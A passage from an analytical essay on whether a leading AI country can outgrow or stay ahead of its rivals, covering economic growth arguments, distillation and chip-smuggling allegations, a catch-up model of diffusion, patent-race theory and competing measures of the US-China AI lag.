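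The follower in this example is always exactly 25 years behind, so if growth stops at some physical limit, the follower catches up 25 years after the leader reaches it. Davidson accepts this, but suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system's resources would keep that share after its technological lead had gone. Davidson leaves open whether it could claim more than its share of output, and he deliberately ignores the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

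### Trade, chips and copying

The equation treats each country as if it traded with no one. Countries that trade grow together, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded without it, their bloc would have three-quarters and would outgrow it. Davidson accepts that a country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with, but he thinks an AI leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's gives roughly this figure.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

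However, no country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to recreate ASML's work before it could make its own advanced chips. Davidson does not find this objection convincing. He imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave to get better terms. But his reply depends on every country losing the same proportion of its output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost three-quarters of its output while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 43%.

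The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy the leader's technology instead of inventing their own, by taking its products apart or distilling its AI models. China and Japan grew faster than the United States in the 20th century partly by adopting existing technology. The leader's own companies would also help its rivals, because they would want to sell AI to foreign factories. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to teach German workers, for example, to build better robots. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany.

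A government could ban such sales, but it would give up income now for a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson thinks this would take a large and well-coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by allies determined to outgrow authoritarian countries. Copying might also be too slow to matter. If the leader's AI made progress a hundred times as fast as people can, a rival that took a year to copy a product would end up with something a century out of date by present standards. But the rival would probably have AI too, and even an older system could speed up the copying.

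The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this would stop a bloc from forming, since a shared ideology could hold it together, and a national government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

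He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, or whether it would work.

Davidson thinks it is plausible, though less likely, that a single company could do the same. A company with a monopoly on the best AI would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, its stock of factories and robots would have to double every month. He had estimated that each doubling would take about a year, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if a burst of software progress came first.

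### Why most economists expect much less

Most economists do not expect AI to make growth accelerate in this way. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to improve substantially by 2030 and the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts were lower, at 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The economists surveyed gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress.

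Even in that scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the economists' median forecast for annual growth was 3.3% by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The AI experts' medians were 3.7% and 5.3%. If a leader grew at 3.5% a year and its rival at 2%, the ratio between their economies would rise by about a third in 20 years, and a hundredfold gap would take more than 300 years to develop. At 5.3% against 2%, the ratio would almost double in 20 years.

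The survey does not test RAND's or Davidson's argument directly, because both assume AI that can do every job, including physical ones. An economy would grow more slowly if people still had to do some essential tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) weighed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and found that most were unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that AI that can broadly replace human labour could plausibly cause explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident it will.

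## What allows a follower to catch up, and when does it give up?

The feedback loops described so far widen a lead only if they outpace the flow of knowledge and equipment to the follower. A follower usually gets both more cheaply than the leader did, because it knows which projects are worth funding. Suppose ten methods look equally promising and cost the same to try, but only one works. A leader who tries them in random order pays for five and a half attempts on average, while a follower who already knows which method works pays for one.

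AI companies spend a great deal on this kind of search. OpenAI would have needed only about a tenth of its 2024 research compute if it could have done just the final training runs. No follower can skip all the other work, since it still has to make a borrowed method work with its own data and chips.

### What leaders publish

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Companies now publish less about their best models, but rivals can still learn what is possible from a product launch. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that had learned to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI did not publish the training method, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, and described how R1 was trained. American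 companies could read that description too, so a follower's publication can also help the leader.

An open-weight model helps a follower more than a paper does, because whoever downloads it avoids the cost of training it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A country with no AI company of its own could therefore get close to the frontier by downloading the model, if it had the hardware to run it. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new users within days of the launch because it had run out of computing capacity.

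Most leading American companies keep their weights private, so open-weight models probably now help countries well behind China more than they help China. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are also starting to keep their best models private.

### Distillation, and what the accused companies say

Distillation uses only a stronger model's answers, so a developer can do it without seeing that model's parameters. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A developer can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers or to write thousands of practice tasks.

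In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers step by step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right, a rival can start copying a new model within a day of its release.

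In June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the story in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment by then. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, who said Anthropic was trying to hold back China's progress.

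In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot denied this, according to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a CNN report. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington calling the charge "entirely unfounded".

The three American security agencies that issued a joint advisory in September went further and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as CyberScoop reports. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment (National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*), and Moonshot declined to comment to AFP (The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*). China's Commerce Ministry argued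 that developers everywhere distil, including American ones, and that calling the practice an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It did not claim that Chinese companies never distil. In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples.

The public evidence of distillation is thin. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't check this. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 calls itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude's writing that people posted online. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*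 (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

Even a complete record of the exchanges would not show how much they improved the Chinese models. The American government has described the benefit in different ways. The September advisory says that distillation lets companies develop frontier models much faster and more cheaply. In an April memorandum, Kratsios said the copies are less capable than the originals but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". That would be true of a company that only copied, but one that spent the savings on its own research could still get ahead.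 Japanese computer makers did well after adopting IBM's design.

### Hiring and theft

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. He turned down a job offer from a senior Apple executive, returned to China and founded Moonshot at 32. He could legally take everything he had learned in America with him. A government can hardly stop this kind of diffusion without keeping foreign students out of its universities, and the leading country benefits when those students stay.

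Some people take documents as well as what they remember. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The charges concerned documents about Google's AI data centres, not model weights.

Stealing a model's weights would give the follower the whole model at once. If each parameter takes up one byte, a model the size of Kimi K3 fills 2.8 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers.

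There is no public evidence that a government has stolen the weights of a leading company's best model, although some reports suggest otherwise. The Washington Examiner describes foreign groups breaking into American networks to extract models, but the memorandum it was reporting on was about distillation. In April Anthropic investigated claims that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, a model it had released only to selected partners (Security Management), but people can use a model without having a copy of its weights.

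A thief who got the weights of the leader's model would match it for a few months, until the next one came out. The thief would need enough chips to run the stolen model for many users, and might not know how to train a successor. But if AI can do much of AI research, the stolen model might help the thief train one.

### Smuggled chips and rented data centres

China cannot legally buy the best American chips, but some reach it anyway. Anthropic's policy paper reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. It also reports, citing American officials and press reports, that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had bought servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand,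 probably for training. The Chinese embassy issued a general denial of his accusations.

According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips that they rent in Southeast Asia, which the export rules allow. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to ban the practice, but by mid-May the Senate had not passed the bill.

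If America tightened its rules, a follower could keep using smuggled chips but might lose access to rented ones. A follower that rents can therefore keep pace for years and then lose much of its compute when one law changes.

### Why six months behind can mean twelve months to catch up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to separate what a follower does for itself from what it gets from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies agreements to pause AI development, and his model of the follower is useful without the rest of the paper. In its simplest form it is

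follower's progress per month = a + δG

Here *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the capability gap, and *δ* is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The wider the gap, the more the follower can copy, and once it catches up there is nothing left to copy.

Suppose the leader advances by one unit a month and the follower keeps pace six units behind. If a is 0.2 and δ is 0.133, the follower makes 0.2 units of its monthly progress by itself and gets the other 0.8 (six times 0.133) from the leader. If the leader then stops, the follower slows down as the gap shrinks, so it takes twelve months to catch up instead of the six it would need at its original speed. The gap falls to about 3.5 units after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.7 after nine. When the gap closes, the follower is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

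The general formula for the time needed to reach a halted leader is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

Let u be the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. The larger u is, the more the catch-up time exceeds the lag.

In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and AI becomes more capable. A follower six months behind then gets 81% of its early progress from diffusion and again needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. The table shows what happens if the follower stays six months behind but does more of its own research.

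| Early progress from diffusion | Follower's own research speed at equal capability (leader = 1) | Months to reach a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing. It needs less than six months because the leader made the same progress with less compute than the follower has now.

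Gan inferred the 81% from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which were judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measurements. The group put the lag at four to eight months. In the simple formula, if the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag means that 94% of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and an eight-month lag means 58%.

The 81% also implies that the follower's own research would go no faster than the leader's would if the leader had only 1.7% of its compute. That is hard to believe if the follower is China, whose companies have found new training methods of their own and probably do better than that. If so, China would need less than 12 months to reach a leader that had halted.

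### What a short lag can hide

In the model, a six-month lag is weak evidence of whether a follower could keep pace alone. In every row but the last, the follower starts out six months behind and moving as fast as the leader, so an outsider who saw only the released models couldn't tell these followers apart. Suppose the leader then cut them off and kept going. In the simple example, a follower that relies on diffusion for 80% of its progress would go from 6 months behind to about 15 and a half within a year, while a follower that did all its own research would still be six months behind.

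Anthropic argues that China is in the first position. It says the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that export controls have failed. Anthropic competes with those companies and supports tighter controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The best test would be to stop the copying and see whether the lag grew, but nobody has managed to stop it. Since February, Anthropic has reported further distillation by seven Chinese laboratories (Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*).

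### Can a leader stop the leaks?

Many people doubt that distillation can be stopped. A company that sells its model's answers to the public also sells them to people who want to train on them. Lawfare says the White House's plan against distillation will not scare Chinese laboratories. Anthropic says that when it bans one fraudulent account, another replaces it, and that a single reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation with ordinary customers' requests. The September advisory adds that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers.

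A company could keep its best model private, as Anthropic largely did with Mythos, but it would give up income that could pay for more chips. It would also have to prevent leaks through its staff and computers. Kratsios is more hopeful and expects better detection to weaken companies that rely on distillation.

The leader may be able to extend its lead by slowing diffusion without stopping it. Gan calculates that if the leader halted, halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5. These gains are small, but halving diffusion helps the leader more if it keeps advancing. In the simple example, the lag would gradually double from 6 months to 12 and then stop growing, because the wider gap would give the follower more to copy. If the leader advances at a steady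 speed, its lead grows without limit only if it stops diffusion entirely and the follower's own research is slower than the leader's.

That conclusion depends on the follower copying the same fraction of the gap however wide it becomes. A follower that is far behind might not be able to use what it gets, as happened at the Soviet factory in Yerevan, which had Japanese machines but poor metals. Distillation also needs chips, so tighter export controls could reduce diffusion as well as the follower's own research. Leaks alone would never put the follower ahead in this model, because diffusion stops when the two are level.

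### When a rival drops out

The follower in Gan's model never gives up, because Gan fixes its effort in advance. Economists have studied patent races to learn when a real competitor would quit. In these races, several firms pay for research, but only the first to make the discovery gets the patent.

Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny lead can be enough to end a patent race. Suppose two firms can see each other's progress, the follower can never get ahead while the leader keeps working, and the patent is worth enough to cover the research costs of one firm but not both. The leader has the better odds, so it can afford to stay in for as long as the follower does. The follower knows this and expects to lose money, so it drops out at once, even if it is only a day behind.

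The follower has more reason to stay in the race if it might leapfrog the leader, for example by speeding up in secret. If the leader notices only after a delay, a follower close behind may already have passed it, so the leader has to keep working hard as a precaution. Once the lead is too large to make up during that delay, the follower drops out.

A follower can also overtake the leader by luck. Suppose the leader needs one more breakthrough, the follower needs two, and each is equally likely to make the next one. The follower has a one in four chance of making the next two and winning, so it should stay in if the rest of the race will cost it less than a quarter of the prize. If the follower needs five breakthroughs, its chance falls to one in 32.

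*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race that depends partly on luck, in which competitors choose how hard to work at every point. In the simplest version, a tug-of-war, each step forward by one side cancels a step by the other. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder when the gap is small. A follower that has bad luck therefore reduces its effort and is likely to fall further behind, without ever having to decide to quit. This could widen a lead in AI even without recursive self-improvement or a large increase in income.

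AI companies have reason to keep racing while they are close to each other. They can see their rivals' products but not the models still in development, and nobody knows who will find the next useful method. If a leader's research sped up enough, luck would matter less, and its rivals might then give up.

### Would a state drop out as a firm does?

A weapon or a technology can be worth a great deal to the second country that gets it, unlike a patent, which is worth nothing to the firm that comes second. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and still ended the American monopoly. A country that is second to build an AI that finds flaws in software can use it to repair its own systems. If coming second is worth the effort, a state has no reason to drop out just because it can't win.

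States may also care more about avoiding defeat than about winning. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the follower has a one in 32 chance of winning it. A firm that loses only what it spends should spend no more than about 3. A state that thinks it would lose a further 1,000 if defeated could justify spending up to about 34 at the same odds.

People who favour racing to build AGI often describe the stakes as a prisoner's dilemma, a view that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out and rejects. Each of two countries gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. The numbers show only the order of preference, and they treat the countries as equals. A follower with no chance of winning might get 0 even if it races, and would save money by stopping.

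Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that losing would be much less frightening if powerful AI did not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner could not dominate the losers, who might eventually catch up. A government that believes this can follow more slowly and spend less, while one that believes the first lead will be final has reason to keep racing even when it is very unlikely to win. American warnings that the winner will dominate permanently may therefore make China less likely to give up.

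Yet many states stay out of expensive races. Anthropic says that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to reach the frontier. Many other countries are American allies and expect to be able to buy what American companies make. China can't count on that, because Anthropic, for one, does not sell access to Claude there.

A state can also reduce its effort without leaving the race. In computing, the Soviet Union behaved much like the discouraged follower in Harris and Vickers's model and settled for copying IBM, but it matched the United States in nuclear weapons at enormous cost.

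## How large is the American lead in AI, and is it growing?

Press reports in late 2026 disagreed about whether the American lead over China was growing. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3% behind their American rivals, the smallest gap on record, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). On 27 November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the gap might grow to nine months. The first figure compares test scores and the second is a forecast in months, so both could be right. In computing power, the United States is much further ahead than either figure suggests.

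### Counting the months

The research institute Epoch AI has the longest record of the calendar lag, based on its Capabilities Index. It found that the lag averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. Every model at the top of the index in those years was American.

The lag fluctuates because companies release models at irregular intervals. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July 2025, four months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached about that level. Later models that year from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored about the same as Qwen3, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. On these figures, the lag had more than doubled by December, to about nine months. The scores are also uncertain, by about three points either way for Qwen3. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an error of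 three points would change the estimated lag by about two and a half months.

CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI scores each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the difference between the two scores determines the odds that the model solves the task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 for ability and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as good. If DeepSeek V4 had an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

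DeepSeek's own results made V4 look about two months behind, but DeepSeek and CAISI mostly used different tests. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics competition, where both scored 96%, but it scored 44% against 78% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, and 32% against 71% on a set of hacking problems. A developer that mostly reports tests like the mathematics competition will look close to the frontier. CAISI's figure is more believable because it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them were not public, so developers could not have trained on those questions. Other developers also report flattering results. SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that laboratories report scores five percentage points higher than independent testers do, and that the difference was about the same for American and Chinese laboratories.

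The size of the American lead depends on the skill tested, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. In July, users of the comparison site Arena rated it above the best American models at building web pages, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American government counterpart, CAISI, published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, the American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. The testers called these results preliminary, and they had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users could not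 have got the same help from them. AISI has separately put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

All of these comparisons use models the public can buy. American companies often keep a finished model to themselves for months while they test it, and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that this "massively flatters" the Chinese laboratories, which can use the same months to keep improving their scores. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason. That figure is a personal estimate, since outsiders can't see what either side has in its laboratories.

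### Percentages and votes

The percentages in the press are harder to interpret than the months. The widely repeated claim that the American lead had shrunk to 2.7% comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The figure is based on scores from Arena, where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, scored 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

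A 39-point lead on Arena means that users would choose the American model about 56% of the time. Expressing that lead as 2.7% means very little, because Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which only differences count and the zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would fall to 1.6%, but users would still prefer the same models. The 2.7% also can't be compared with the gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points that Stanford reported for May 2023, because those were differences in the share of test questions answered correctly.

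Votes also make models look more alike than they are. Most people ask a chatbot for things that any good model can do, such as drafting an email, and then choose the answer whose style they prefer. Two models could split those votes almost evenly even if one were far better at breaking into a network.

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap comes from LiveBench, a set of puzzles and tasks with a maximum score of 100. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The gap had been about 15% earlier in 2026 and 9% in May. Chinese models did improve on this test, but near the top of the scale, a large difference in ability can produce only a small difference in scores. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

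Tom's Hardware used the Artificial Analysis index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so part of the gap's recent growth comes from the change in method. The warning about nine months was based instead on an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and on the assumption that Chinese companies would slip further if they lost access to rented chips and could no longer learn from American models' answers.

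The open-weight lag differs from the Chinese lag, although most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. The open-weight lag would shrink without any progress in China if an American company released a better open-weight model, and it would overstate China's lag if a Chinese company kept its best model private. In late November the two lags were equal on Artificial Analysis's index because Kimi K3.1 Pro was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one.

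Even for the same models, the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, and by eight points on its index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months of progress. The two figures can both be right if the leading models improved in jumps. If a leader gained eight points in a single release four months ago, it is four months ahead, even though such a gain normally takes seven.

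### Chips and money

Estimates of computing power differ much less on who is ahead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's excludes compute that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia or Thailand. Smuggled chips are harder to count, but Epoch's median estimate is that they made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025.

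Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures come from Epoch AI, which counts chips by buyer, wherever they are installed, and warns that its count does not capture every owner. Both this method and the previous one put most of the world's supply under American control, and this one suggests that the share is rising.

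China's own chips come mainly from Huawei. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could be around 1% by 2028. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic cites an estimate of 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027.

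Huawei's share of the world's AI compute can fall even while its chip sales grow quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips this year, up 60% from $7.5 billion in 2025. But Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and a producer that grows by 60% in such a market loses about half of its share every year. Revenue is only a rough guide to computing power, since newer chips deliver more computing power per dollar. The revenue figures are also uncertain. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* puts Huawei's revenue from these chips at $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025 alone. At that rate, Huawei would earn $19 billion in 2026, far more than the $12 billion it reportedly expects.

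Two shortages hold Huawei back. The first is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Epoch considers this the main bottleneck and does not expect Chinese factories to relieve it in time for Huawei to catch Nvidia by 2030. The second is extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Without them, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to print each fine layer in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. According to press reports in December 2025, a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government aimed to achieve by 2028. China should need less than the two decades ASML took, because it already knows the method works, but the prototype is still far from ready for factory use.

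The gap in spending is about as large as the gap in chips. The Next Web reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, compared with about 12 times in 2024. These figures leave out state money, which probably matters more in China. Spending on compute is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined.

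| Measure | Date | Value | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar lag on the Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Up and down |
| Calendar lag on 16 benchmarks (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months | Roughly steady |
| Calendar lag on cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Unclear |
| Lag of open-weight models, from any country (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months | Unclear |
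| User votes on Arena (Stanford HAI) | March 2026 | 39 points, or "2.7%" | Shrinking |
| LiveBench score (The Business Times) | October 2026 | 3% | Shrinking, from 15% earlier in the year |
| Artificial Analysis index (Tom's Hardware) | November 2026 | 65 against 47 | Growing, but the method changed |
| Share of AI compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% against 10% | Probably growing |
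| Huawei's output of compute compared with Nvidia's (Epoch AI) | 2026 | Under 4% | American lead growing: Huawei's share could fall to around 1% by 2028 |
| Private investment in AI (The Next Web) | April 2026 | 23 to 1 | Growing, from about 12 to 1 |

The American lead in chips and money is growing, while the lead in models has stayed at about six to nine months, with no clear trend. That lead may have started to grow in the autumn of 2026, based on a few new American models, a revised index and some delayed Chinese releases. The next good Chinese model could weaken that evidence.

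### Why models stay close while compute diverges

More compute improves a model, but each further step takes several times as much compute as the last. The lead in months therefore grows by roughly the same amount each time the leader's compute doubles relative to the follower's. According to ChinaTalk, the Washington think tank Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. The institute calculates from past trends that this alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead.

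The expected lead is 13 months at a ratio of 16, which is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If the American advantage grew from 16 times to 32 times, the expected lead would rise only to about 16 months. Irregular release dates alone have moved the measured lag by more than three months within half a year. A large change in chips could easily go unnoticed in the models for some time, especially as companies need months to install new chips and train on them.

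The measured lag is only about half of the 13 months expected from compute alone. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference, about six and a half months, to distillation. ChinaTalk thinks copying in a wider sense accounts for somewhat more, because Chinese companies can also buy training data and practice environments cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price. Chinese companies may instead get more out of each chip, but ChinaTalk doubts this because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and should find more shortcuts. The two explanations can't be separated by starting from compute and assigning the remainder to copying. If Chinese researchers use compute more efficiently than the institute assumes, distillation accounts for less than six and a half months.

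tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore argue that "how many months behind" is the wrong question for anyone deciding whether America can afford to slow down. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchases and espionage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes a similar distinction in a joint report of November. It describes Chinese models as near the frontier but says that much of their "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American ones.

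### What export controls have done so far

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Epoch's record of the lag begins in 2023, so it has no data from before the controls for comparison. A steady lag of seven months might mean that the controls have failed, or the lag might have been two months without them.

The controls have clearly restricted China's supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that they cap the most important ways for Huawei to increase its output, and its paper *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that limits on chipmaking equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips at scale. Chinese chips also come with buggy, poorly documented software, so Epoch expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. But the controls can't explain the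 whole difference in compute, because Chinese companies invest a small fraction of what American ones do and would have fewer chips even if they could buy them freely.

American policy has been inconsistent. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire, who thinks the export controls should stay, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 was the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale there. Regulatory delays then held up the sales, while Beijing encouraged companies to buy Huawei's chips. Some of China's chip shortage in 2026 may therefore be Beijing's own choice.

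The best evidence that the controls are now delaying Chinese models comes from the market for rented chips. In the autumn of 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on what data centres elsewhere in Asia may rent to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has since delayed its releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. Bloomberg found that data centres in the region had spare computing capacity, which is consistent with Chinese customers having left. This evidence covers only a few weeks and one company, and a delayed release can have many causes. If the controls are working, other Chinese laboratories should also delay releases during 2027.

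DeepSeek has responded to the chip restrictions by adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks such work explains part of China's progress and casts doubt on the usefulness of the restrictions. The restrictions may both help and hinder that progress, since a follower short of chips has more reason to build its own but fewer to train on while it does so.

### What interested parties say

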